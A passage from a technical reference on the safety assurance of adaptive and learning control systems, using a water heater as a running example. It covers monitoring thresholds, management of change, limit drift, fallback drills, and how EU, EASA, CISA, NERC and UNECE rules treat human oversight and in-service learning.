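When limits change, their indicators have to change too. Diemert and Weber's indicator for the heater counts time above 85.5 °C. If the trip point were 84.5 °C, the heater would normally shut off before reaching that temperature, so the indicator would stay near zero however badly the controller performed.

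Checking each input against its permitted range will miss some drift. For example, water temperature and flow rate may each be within range even though no test combined water that warm with flow that slow. The check should compare combinations of readings with those in the test data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes SMIRK, an automotive system that pairs its safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike its training data. Experts then review the inputs that the monitor flags. Reviewers should also rule out a faulty instrument, since a drifting thermometer can make it look as if the water temperature has changed.

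Operator overrides are hard to interpret. *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems* (Hentati and Moldovan, 2026) describes *automation surprise*, in which a system behaves differently from what its operator expected. An override may be a sign of this, so the operator's reason is worth recording. A fall in overrides may mean that the system has improved or that operators have stopped paying attention. Planting faults to see whether operators notice them can help distinguish the two.

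### Setting thresholds and responding to alarms

A threshold that is too low causes false alarms, and one that is too high delays real ones. Suppose the backup took over twice a week on average during trials, and handovers occur independently. The table shows how two thresholds perform if the rate later triples to six a week:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms at the normal rate | Average time to detect the tripling |
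|---|---|---|
| 5 handovers in a week | One every 19 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 7 handovers in a week | One every 4 years | 2.5 weeks |

For a single heater, a threshold of seven is probably better than five. A company with 1,000 heaters would still get four or five false alarms a week at seven, compared with about 53 at five.

Denney and Pai's *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* gives an example of a very strict threshold. An aircraft taxis using a neural network to estimate its position, and a safeguard should disengage the network when the aircraft strays too far. In the paper's invented figures, the safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. The alarm goes off if the safeguard fails more than twice in ten operations. A safeguard exactly as reliable as in the tests would set off the alarm about 47 per cent of the time, so one alarm is weak evidence that anything has changed.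 Engineers should calculate this false-alarm rate for every threshold before using it.

People need to choose the response to each alarm in advance. For a fleet of vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues suggest responses that range from lowering the speed to imposing geofences to grounding the whole fleet. How quickly the operator must respond depends on the size of the fleet and the increase in risk. The heater can carry out its first responses automatically if they only make it more cautious.

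Ratiu and colleagues also propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If an accident happens without any earlier warning, the set of indicators is incomplete. If new alarms arrive before engineers have analysed the previous ones, the team is overloaded and should restrict operation immediately. If an alarm returns after a fix, the fix did not work. The proposal still needs validation, but a plant could make these three checks with an ordinary incident log.

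### Limits that follow the conditions

A fixed limit has to suit the worst conditions. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, but 50 metres if a wet road halves that rate. A single minimum distance is therefore longer than necessary on the dry road or too short on the wet one. *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, compares such fixed safeguards to the light barriers that protect people from machines.

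Under *dynamic risk management*, a system adjusts its safety limits to current conditions. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a loop like the one for adaptation. The system monitors itself and its surroundings, assesses what it can currently do safely, estimates the risk of its intended actions, and plans its behaviour accordingly.

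One example of assessing capabilities is a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's maker cannot know which tractor a farmer will use, so each machine carries a *conditional safety certificate*, which lists the machine's safety guarantees and the conditions under which each holds. Experts check the certificates beforehand. When the farmer connects the machines, software works out which guarantees apply to the combination, and the baler can set a maximum speed to match. This resembles a Type II adaptation because the software selects only among guarantees that people have already approved.

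The heater could likewise calculate its trip point from the level in its tank:

| Fastest possible warming | Trip point |
|---|---|
| 1 °C per second | 87.5 °C |
| 2 °C per second | 86 °C |
| 3 °C per second | 84.5 °C |

But if a faulty level sensor showed a full tank, the heater would use a trip point of 86 °C when it needed 84.5 °C. A cautious compromise is to let the calculation lower the trip point below 86 °C but never raise it above that. This gives up some of the extra performance that dynamic risk management is meant to provide. The calculation also has to run in the protection system, where the adapting part cannot change it.

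Fraunhofer argues that engineers should write the rules for such adjustments and decide what risk is acceptable, while the system only follows the rules. Schneider and colleagues also keep a conventional last layer of protection. They have built parts of the loop, including a proof of concept for estimating risk, but they call the whole loop a vision and say that work on combining the parts is just beginning.

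### Safety cases that change with the evidence

In a *dynamic safety case*, data from operation update part of the argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) requires that the argument for an automated vehicle never be invalid after deployment. If the heater's assumption about warming fails, the claim that the trip point is low enough fails too. To meet the same standard, the heater would have to restrict itself at once, for example by capping its power, rather than wait for someone to rewrite the safety case.

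Some dynamic safety cases also calculate how confident people should be in each claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. If $r$ observations support the claim and $s$ count against it,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

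After ten favourable observations, belief is 0.83 and uncertainty 0.17. After a thousand, uncertainty is only 0.002.

They applied the method to software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. During simulated driving, the method examined ten camera frames at a time and counted a violation whenever the software missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Frames without a violation raised confidence gradually, whereas violations immediately turned some belief into disbelief. This immediate drop deliberately departs from ordinary statistics, in which one bad frame would barely change a figure based on 2,440 observations.

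The simulator had a record of where every cone was. A car on a real road has no such record, so identifying what it missed would require another sensor or people reviewing the images later. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although one hidden row of cones could affect several groups.

Herd and Heinemann recommend responding only after a drop in confidence has lasted a set period, so the system does not keep switching back and forth. That suits slow decisions such as retraining a model, but when the heater is close to a limit, it is safer to restrict it immediately and wait for a period of good behaviour before lifting the restriction. Herd and Heinemann also suggest increasing the uncertainty as evidence gets older.

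Operators can already use indicators with fixed thresholds and responses. Methods that calculate confidence or risk automatically are less mature, and Denney and Pai describe their software as a preliminary implementation. For now, a calculated figure is a good reason to investigate or restrict a system, but not to relax its limits.

### A procedure for changing a limit

A limit may need tightening within seconds, but relaxing one is rarely urgent. The operator on duty and the protection system may therefore tighten the heater's limits at any time. They must stay within a range that engineers have checked, because a maximum temperature set too low could let bacteria grow.

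Only the party that set a limit should be able to relax it, based on an engineer's written evidence and a review by someone who does not benefit from the change. Restoring the old value after a temporary tightening also counts as relaxing the limit, unless the person who approved the tightening specified when it would end.

For any change other than an emergency tightening, the steps might be:

1. **State the reason and the evidence**, such as a measurement of 3 °C per second at full power with the flow stopped.
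2. **List everything that depends on the limit.** For the trip point, this includes the safety filter, the handover to the backup and the indicators. It also includes the earlier proof that the water stays between 75 and 85 °C in normal running, which no longer rules out unnecessary trips if the trip point is 84.5 °C.
3. **Repeat the affected checks.** The engineer should test the cut-out at its new trip point and rerun the simulations with less water, but need not inspect the wiring again if nobody has altered it.
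4. **Obtain approval** from the person responsible for the limit, with an end date if the change is temporary.
5. **Change all the related values together** while the heater is off, then read them back from the equipment.
6. **Tell the operators** what has changed, and train them if necessary, before the heater restarts.
7. **Record** the old and new values, the reason, the evidence, the approver and the date, and update the safety case.
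8. **Plan how to undo the change.** Keep the old values as a complete set, together with the conditions under which they are safe. If the tank is still low, going back to 86 °C would bring back the danger.

An emergency tightening goes through the same steps afterwards.

Much of this is established practice in chemical plants, where people call it *management of change*. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires employers that handle highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for it. Before a change, employers must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time period and who must authorise it. They must train workers whose jobs the change affects before the process restarts, and check at least every three years that people are following the procedures.

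OSHA exempts "replacements in kind", such as swapping a valve for an identical one. An adaptive system needs a similar distinction, or every retuning would require paperwork. Switching between the heater's ten proven settings is like a replacement in kind, because people have already approved all ten. Adding an eleventh setting is a change, and so is each new neural network in a Type III heater. For these networks, the procedure has to cover the method that generates and tests them.

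Vehicle manufacturers must follow comparable rules for software updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires them to record the purpose of each update, the systems it may affect, the conditions for installing it and confirmation that it passed verification. They must also work out whether earlier test results still cover the updated vehicle. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, assessors audit how the manufacturer manages updates. UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* explains that the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails or stops partway.

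The heater's procedure follows the vehicle rules for checking old evidence and for planning how to undo a change, because OSHA's management-of-change clause does not require a reversal plan. Both sets of rules are designed for changes that people start and finish, so they work well for a revised trip point but are harder to apply to a system that revises itself every few minutes.

### When limits loosen little by little

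Years without trouble make a limit look too strict. Suppose a building's owner wants fewer shutdowns and asks to raise the trip point from 86 °C to 86.5 °C. Nothing bad happens, so a few months later the owner asks for another half degree. After five such requests, the trip point is 88.5 °C, and in the worst case the water could reach 92.5 °C even with a full tank.

Five years without an incident is very weak evidence that the changes are safe. If they made dangerous overheating ten times as likely, from once in 1,000 years to once in 100, the chance of five years without an incident would fall only from 99.5 to 95 per cent.

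Denney and Pai's taxiing example shows how such practical drift can build up. To use the runway more efficiently, operators let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard disengages the neural network. The safeguard then fails to meet its original requirement four times in ten operations. The estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 per operation, but the risk stays in the same category. When operators also delay the emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the approved figure, and this can happen without any aircraft leaving the runway.

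Denney and Pai would keep counting failures against the original requirement, even after operators have relaxed it, and track the ratio of the current risk to the approved risk. The heater's owner could similarly require each request to state the total change since the first approval. The fifth request would then show a total rise of 2.5 °C.

Denney and Pai distinguish between practical drift, which comes from changes within the system, and drift in its surroundings. The two kinds of drift need different remedies. If people have gradually loosened a limit, they can usually restore it, but if the water supply has changed, engineers have to recalculate the limit.

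### Practising without the adaptive system

At some point the adaptive system will be unavailable because a computer has failed or an alarm has stopped it from adapting. The heater then has to run on fixed gains or under an operator's manual control, and either may have become less reliable through lack of use. Engineers may have tested the fixed gains only with a full tank, and operators may have forgotten how the heater responds or never learned.

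A drill can test both the equipment and the people. Every six months, at a quiet time and with the cut-out active, staff could switch off the adapting part and run the heater on option 1 for a shift. For one hour of that shift, an operator would set the heating power by hand. They would record:

- how long the changeover took;
- how close the water came to its limits;
- how often the operator was wrong about which mode or setting was in use;
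- anything else that stopped working, such as a flow display that got its data from the adapting part.

Manual control may be practical for one heater but not for many. If each heater needs two minutes of attention every half hour, one person can look after 15, so 1,000 heaters would need 67 people at a time. A large fleet therefore needs fixed settings as its fallback, and its drills should focus on switching many heaters to those settings at once.

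Six months is a starting point, and the owner should adjust it to how quickly skills fade and staff change. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and the plant holds a drill every three years, about half the staff just before a drill will never have taken part in one. Some drills should be unannounced, because staff who know the date may reread the manual the day before.

If the staff or the fixed settings fail a drill, the safety case cannot rely on that fallback until they pass. Until then, the owner needs another safe way to respond if the adaptive system fails, such as shutting the heater down.

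## What regulators require in infrastructure and transport

Management-of-change rules apply to a chemical plant whether or not its software adapts. Rules written specifically for AI are newer, and as of December 2026 most are voluntary, unfinished or not yet applicable. Anyone seeking or giving approval for an adaptive system first has to work out which documents are binding.

The most specific advice for power, water and industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with eight other agencies from seven countries, including the US. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the heater's controller. The guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems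 have not started because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July.

In aviation, EASA described what it expects of machine learning in its 2024 concept paper. It has since formally proposed rules in NPA 2025-07 and published a draft third issue of the concept paper. For road vehicles, UNECE has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems to go with its existing rules on software updates.

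| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NERC's grid standards and US reactor rules | Binding, whatever software the operator uses |
| EU AI Act, duties for critical infrastructure | Law, but the duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary |
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Guidance, which EASA can make binding on a single project |
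| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates | Binding in countries that apply it |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Draft finished in January 2026; in force in early 2027 at the earliest |

The concept paper can already affect certification, because EASA applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one particular product. The formal proposal is further from taking effect. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

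### Which systems the EU's AI Act will cover

SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists critical infrastructure among the areas where the EU AI Act's rules start to apply on 2 December 2027. For critical infrastructure, these rules cover AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as lifts start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley gives a date of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include those of a city-owned water utility. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU delayed the rules partly so that technical standards would be ready before companies had to comply.

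Whether an AI system faces the AI Act's high-risk duties depends largely on what counts as a safety component. The amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Cooley adds that AI which only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically face the high-risk duties if its failure creates no such danger.

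Suppose a district heating company uses the adaptive heater's controller on a large scale. The adapting part has no safety function, since its job is to heat water quickly, but it is still a safety component if bad gains could scald someone. If an independent cut-out prevents scalding whatever the gains are, the company can argue that the adapting part is not a safety component. The choice between a Type 0 design and the other types may therefore determine the system's legal class as well as the content of its safety case. The company should confirm this reading with the authority before relying on it.

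A system on the market before the start date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. Cooley explains that later units of the same type and model are exempt too. This rule is hard to apply to a machine that changes itself. If the company buys its controllers in mid-2027 and they adopt new gains in 2028, someone may ask whether the design has changed significantly. The supplier can answer much more easily if it listed the permitted changes before the sale.

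Machinery, aircraft, road vehicles and trains come under their own sector's rules instead. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. For aircraft, lawmakers must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when they write rules on AI safety components. The same clause covers road vehicles, according to the text on the website *EU AI Act*. Aircraft makers therefore have to wait for EASA's version of the requirements, and its first attempt is NPA 2025-07.

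### Whether the system may learn in service

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The heater's ten proven settings easily fit that description. A Type III heater is harder to place, because its provider can describe in advance how it will generate and test new networks, but not the networks themselves.

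The Machinery Regulation addresses "self-evolving" machines more directly. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body must assess the machine. These provisions come close to separating limits from adaptation, since they allow a machine to learn a great deal as long as it cannot change the limits.

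CISA neither forbids learning in service nor sets conditions for approving it. It tells owners to keep refining their models with new plant data and to validate them in simulation before deployment, which amounts to a series of frozen releases. For AI that is "actively updating control logic", it asks for points at which a person can intervene, which can be triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the system's state. For example, the heater could hold new gains for an engineer's approval whenever its two thermometers disagree by more than 2 °C.

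CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false answers. This rules out a language model that decides whether the conditions for option 9 hold, but not necessarily one that picks from a Type I menu, where every option is safe.

CISA also suggests that operators can shift software safety thresholds from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as they gain experience. Anomaly detection helps them notice drift early, but it depends on a model of what is normal, so a hard limit such as the heater's still needs a fixed trip point.

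North American grid standards treat a program's decision the same as a person's. If self-tuning software pushes a line past its operating limit, the grid operator has the same deadline for correcting the violation as if a person had caused it. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require utilities to authorise and document configuration changes to their more important control systems. These rules were written for changes made by people, so a utility with a self-tuning system should agree with its auditor beforehand which adaptations count as configuration changes.

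US reactor rules raise a similar problem. A company may change its plant without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's prior approval only if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications alone and passes several tests, one of which is that it must not make an accident more than minimally more likely. A controller that changes itself would need a single evaluation covering every change it can make, which is feasible if it picks from a short list of changes but very hard if it is a neural network that rewrites itself. In May 2025 the president ordered the Commission to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026, so applicants should check the current text of each rule.

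Aviation is stricter. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only frozen models, and the FAA still treats learning systems as a research topic. According to Unmanned Airspace, NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning for systems that assist people or work with them, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow later. EASA announced in June that the proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, but this does not imply permission to learn in flight, because engineers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before takeoff.

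The UN rules on software updates have much the same effect for road vehicles, because they require the manufacturer to document and verify every update. A fleet can collect data for the next release, but a car that rewrote its own driving software would bypass those checks.

European railways have been the most cautious. Their long-standing software standard, EN 50128, recommended against AI-based fault correction and self-reconfiguring software in safety-related functions. EN 50716 has since replaced it. Driverless metros still leave some room for adaptation because one system drives the train and a separate protection system brakes it if it exceeds the safe speed or gets too close to the train ahead. As in the Type 0 argument, the driving system could therefore learn to brake more smoothly on wet rails, provided it could not affect the protection system.

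### How critical a learned function may be

EASA limits the use of machine learning even when models are frozen. Aviation authorities assign each component an assurance level from A to E by the worst effect its failure could have, and EASA's 2024 paper initially rules out machine learning at the highest levels. The table below lists these levels with the usual failure targets for large aeroplanes. Its last column gives the failure-free hours needed to support each target by testing alone, calculated with the 3/n rule.

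| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning | Target failure rate per flight hour | Test hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | No | No | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | No | No | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | Yes | No | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | Yes | Yes | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

EASA attributes the restriction to its limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for meeting the hardest objectives. The test hours may be another reason to stop at level C. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours in one year but would need a century to reach 30 million. Above level C, an applicant has to argue from the design, and nobody can yet do that well for a large neural network.

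Aircraft designers can often give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component protects against its failure. ASTM's run-time assurance standard for aircraft depends on this reasoning. EASA's paper does not allow this reduction for items inside a machine-learning component, a second restriction that matters more than the first for the designs in this reference. As written, it seems to require the same level for a learned taxiing controller whether or not it has a simple, verified monitor. EASA intends to revisit the restriction as it gains experience.

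### Who must be able to intervene

| Rule or guidance | Who | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's standards | A certified system operator | Direct the grid in real time |
| US reactor rules | A licensed operator | Manipulate the reactor's controls |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A competent person whom the system's user appoints | Disregard, override or stop the system |
| EASA, Level 2 | The pilot or air traffic controller | Override any action at any time |
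| EASA's draft, Level 3 | A remote supervisor, or nobody | Step in after an alert |
| German road law | A "technical supervisor" | Deactivate the car, or release a manoeuvre that it proposes |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the most detailed general duty. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it. People must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Stopping a water pumping station or a power grid may itself be dangerous, unlike switching off a heater, so the provider needs a backup controller that takes over when someone presses the button.

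Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a low standard, because a person who knows about the bias may still miss most of the system's wrong proposals. EASA asks applicants whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That is more demanding, because a company can answer it properly only by testing its staff.

The hardest case is a system with no person watching. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes two arrangements for it. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the system in the person's place. The essay presents both as ways to satisfy Article 14, but delegated oversight is difficult to reconcile with the article's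 wording, which calls for oversight by natural persons. EASA may have enough latitude to allow it, since aviation rules only have to take the article into account. Whatever the law allows, an independent oversight system is a safety monitor, and engineers should judge it as one.

German law gives the technical supervisor of a driverless car both a veto and a power of approval. The supervisor can switch the car off at any time, and the car can propose a manoeuvre that it will not carry out until the supervisor approves it. If the supervisor doesn't respond, the car must put itself into a state of minimal risk. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes licensed operators responsible for vehicles with nobody in charge on board, and the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards,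 and states decide whether driverless cars may operate. That helps explain why robotaxi companies could decline to tell a senator how often their cars request help.

CISA tells owners to limit how far AI actively controls a plant without a human in the loop, and to make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the switch, and include bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident procedures. CISA recognises that staff may lose the skills for manual control, and recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

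### What evidence regulators ask for

The rules differ both in what evidence they require and in who checks it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a critical-infrastructure system assesses its own compliance. The provider needs a risk management process, technical documentation, automatic logs and evidence of accuracy and robustness, but no outside body has to examine them first. A machine whose safety function learns does need an outside assessment. In European rail, the company proposing a significant change must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessor then reviews the work. The company can use comparison for a driverless train that resembles an existing one, but an adaptive train would have few similar systems to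 be compared with.

EASA asks for the most detail about learning. Its term *learning assurance* covers the planned steps that show engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Because nobody can trace a trained network's weights to requirements, learning assurance concentrates on the data. The applicant has to:

- define the operating domain for the learned component, including ranges that depend on one another;
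- state how accurate, complete and representative the data must be, and where they came from;
- keep separate sets of data for training, validation and testing;
- detect inputs unlike the training data, and record enough in service to reveal drift;
- pass any requirement that emerges during training back to the safety assessment.

For the heater, the first item would include a rule that very cold inflow counts as covered only at flow rates that appear in the data. The last item is easy to overlook. If engineers find during training that the network works only when the flow meter sends a reading every half second, that becomes a new requirement on the meter, and the people assessing the whole heater need to know about it.

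CISA says owners should test AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop, and only then in the working plant. They should log the AI's decisions under its own identity so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's. CISA also warns that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment. It does not specify how much testing is enough, so owners still have to work that out from the safety case.

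The draft UN regulation on automated driving relies on a safety case, as UL 4600 does. The manufacturer must also pass an audit of its safety management, submit the vehicle to tests, and monitor and report on the vehicle's performance in service. For a system that adapts, the reporting may be the most useful requirement, since it continues after the evidence used for approval starts to become outdated.

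Nuclear regulators are still working out what to expect of AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a strategic plan in 2023 to prepare its staff to review AI, but the plan does not set criteria for approval. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), available on the British nuclear regulator's website, treats data-driven behaviour, differences in the life cycle and unexpected behaviours as challenges for assurance.

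An applicant in any of these sectors can save time by talking to the authority early. EASA recommends non-binding technical exchanges before discussing a detailed route to approval. It suggests asking what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will detect drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For an adaptive system, it makes sense to also ask what the system may change about itself and who approved the list of permitted changes.

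### Do the rules hold back useful adaptation?

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that the aviation industry is assessing whether the costs of complying with EASA's proposal could slow development. Any safety evidence costs something, so a stronger objection is that certifiers traditionally consider what happens when a system fails and give no credit for the accidents it prevents. If a learned system would prevent ten crashes over a fleet's lifetime and cause one, an approval process that considers only the crash it causes could reject it, even though it would save many lives.

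EASA partly accepts this argument in Proposed Issue 03, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step. A dedicated EASA board would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a fixed minimum. If EASA kept its present ceiling, a one-step reduction could allow supervised learning to be used for some level B functions.

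The benefit may be hard to demonstrate, because the best evidence comes from service and the system cannot enter service without approval. EASA's draft would let systems gather data in "shadow operations", but they have no control during these, so the remaining evidence would have to come from historical accidents and simulation.

The ban on lower assurance levels for protected components is probably the clearest case of a rule stricter than the engineering requires. Automatic ground collision avoidance already relies on a simple monitor and backup. Learned software may need such protection more often than a trained pilot does, but that justifies asking for evidence of how often the protection would act, not refusing any credit for it.

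Useful adaptations that the rules prevent are harder to find outside aviation and rail. CISA's guidance would not forbid a factory from using AI that retrains itself daily within fixed limits, as in the trial of cooling in commercial buildings, and the AI Act allows learning that the provider has planned for. Engineering methods are also weakest in the areas with the strictest rules, such as software that rewrites a safety function, so loosening those rules would not supply the missing evidence.

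### Is adoption outrunning safeguards?

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue in *Load-Bearing* that the greater danger is that US infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They argue that the stakes are higher now because a failed AI model at a bank may only send a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

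They argue for putting safeguards in place now, while doing so is cheapest. Fixing problems becomes more expensive once a utility has built its operations around AI, and as AI gradually replaces staff, fewer people remain who could intervene in real time or reverse course.

The second part matters for the rules on intervention, nearly all of which depend on a qualified person being available. If one operator can run 15 heaters by hand, a plant with 60 needs four operators to fall back on manual control. If that plant has cut its staff to two after years of reliable automation, it no longer has that fallback, although its procedures still list it.

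It is less clear how far infrastructure already depends on AI that changes itself. CISA's examples of AI in the operational layers of a plant are mostly predictive models that spot anomalies or forecast maintenance. The models it describes in local controllers are small and trained beforehand. Such models can still do harm when they fail, but owners can test them before use and switch many of them off without stopping the plant. The claim that adoption has already outpaced safeguards is therefore less certain for adaptive control than for AI in general. The case for acting now is stronger, because most owners have not yet rebuilt their operations around systems that adapt.

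The timing of the rules also supports Pendleton and colleagues. Until December 2027, a European utility can put an adaptive controller into service without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties. In the United States, the most specific guidance is voluntary. Complaints that rules are too tight and that they are too loose can both be right, because the first are mainly about aircraft and the second mainly about power and water.

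Owners can close part of the gap through their contracts. CISA suggests requiring suppliers to disclose the AI features in their equipment, report any sign that the AI could give improper advice or act inappropriately, and let the operator disable those features. It also suggests asking whether the equipment can work without a constant connection to the supplier. For an adaptive system, the contract should also list everything the system may change and require the supplier to ask before adding to that list. These terms bind the supplier once both sides sign, but no regulator yet requires owners to ask for them.
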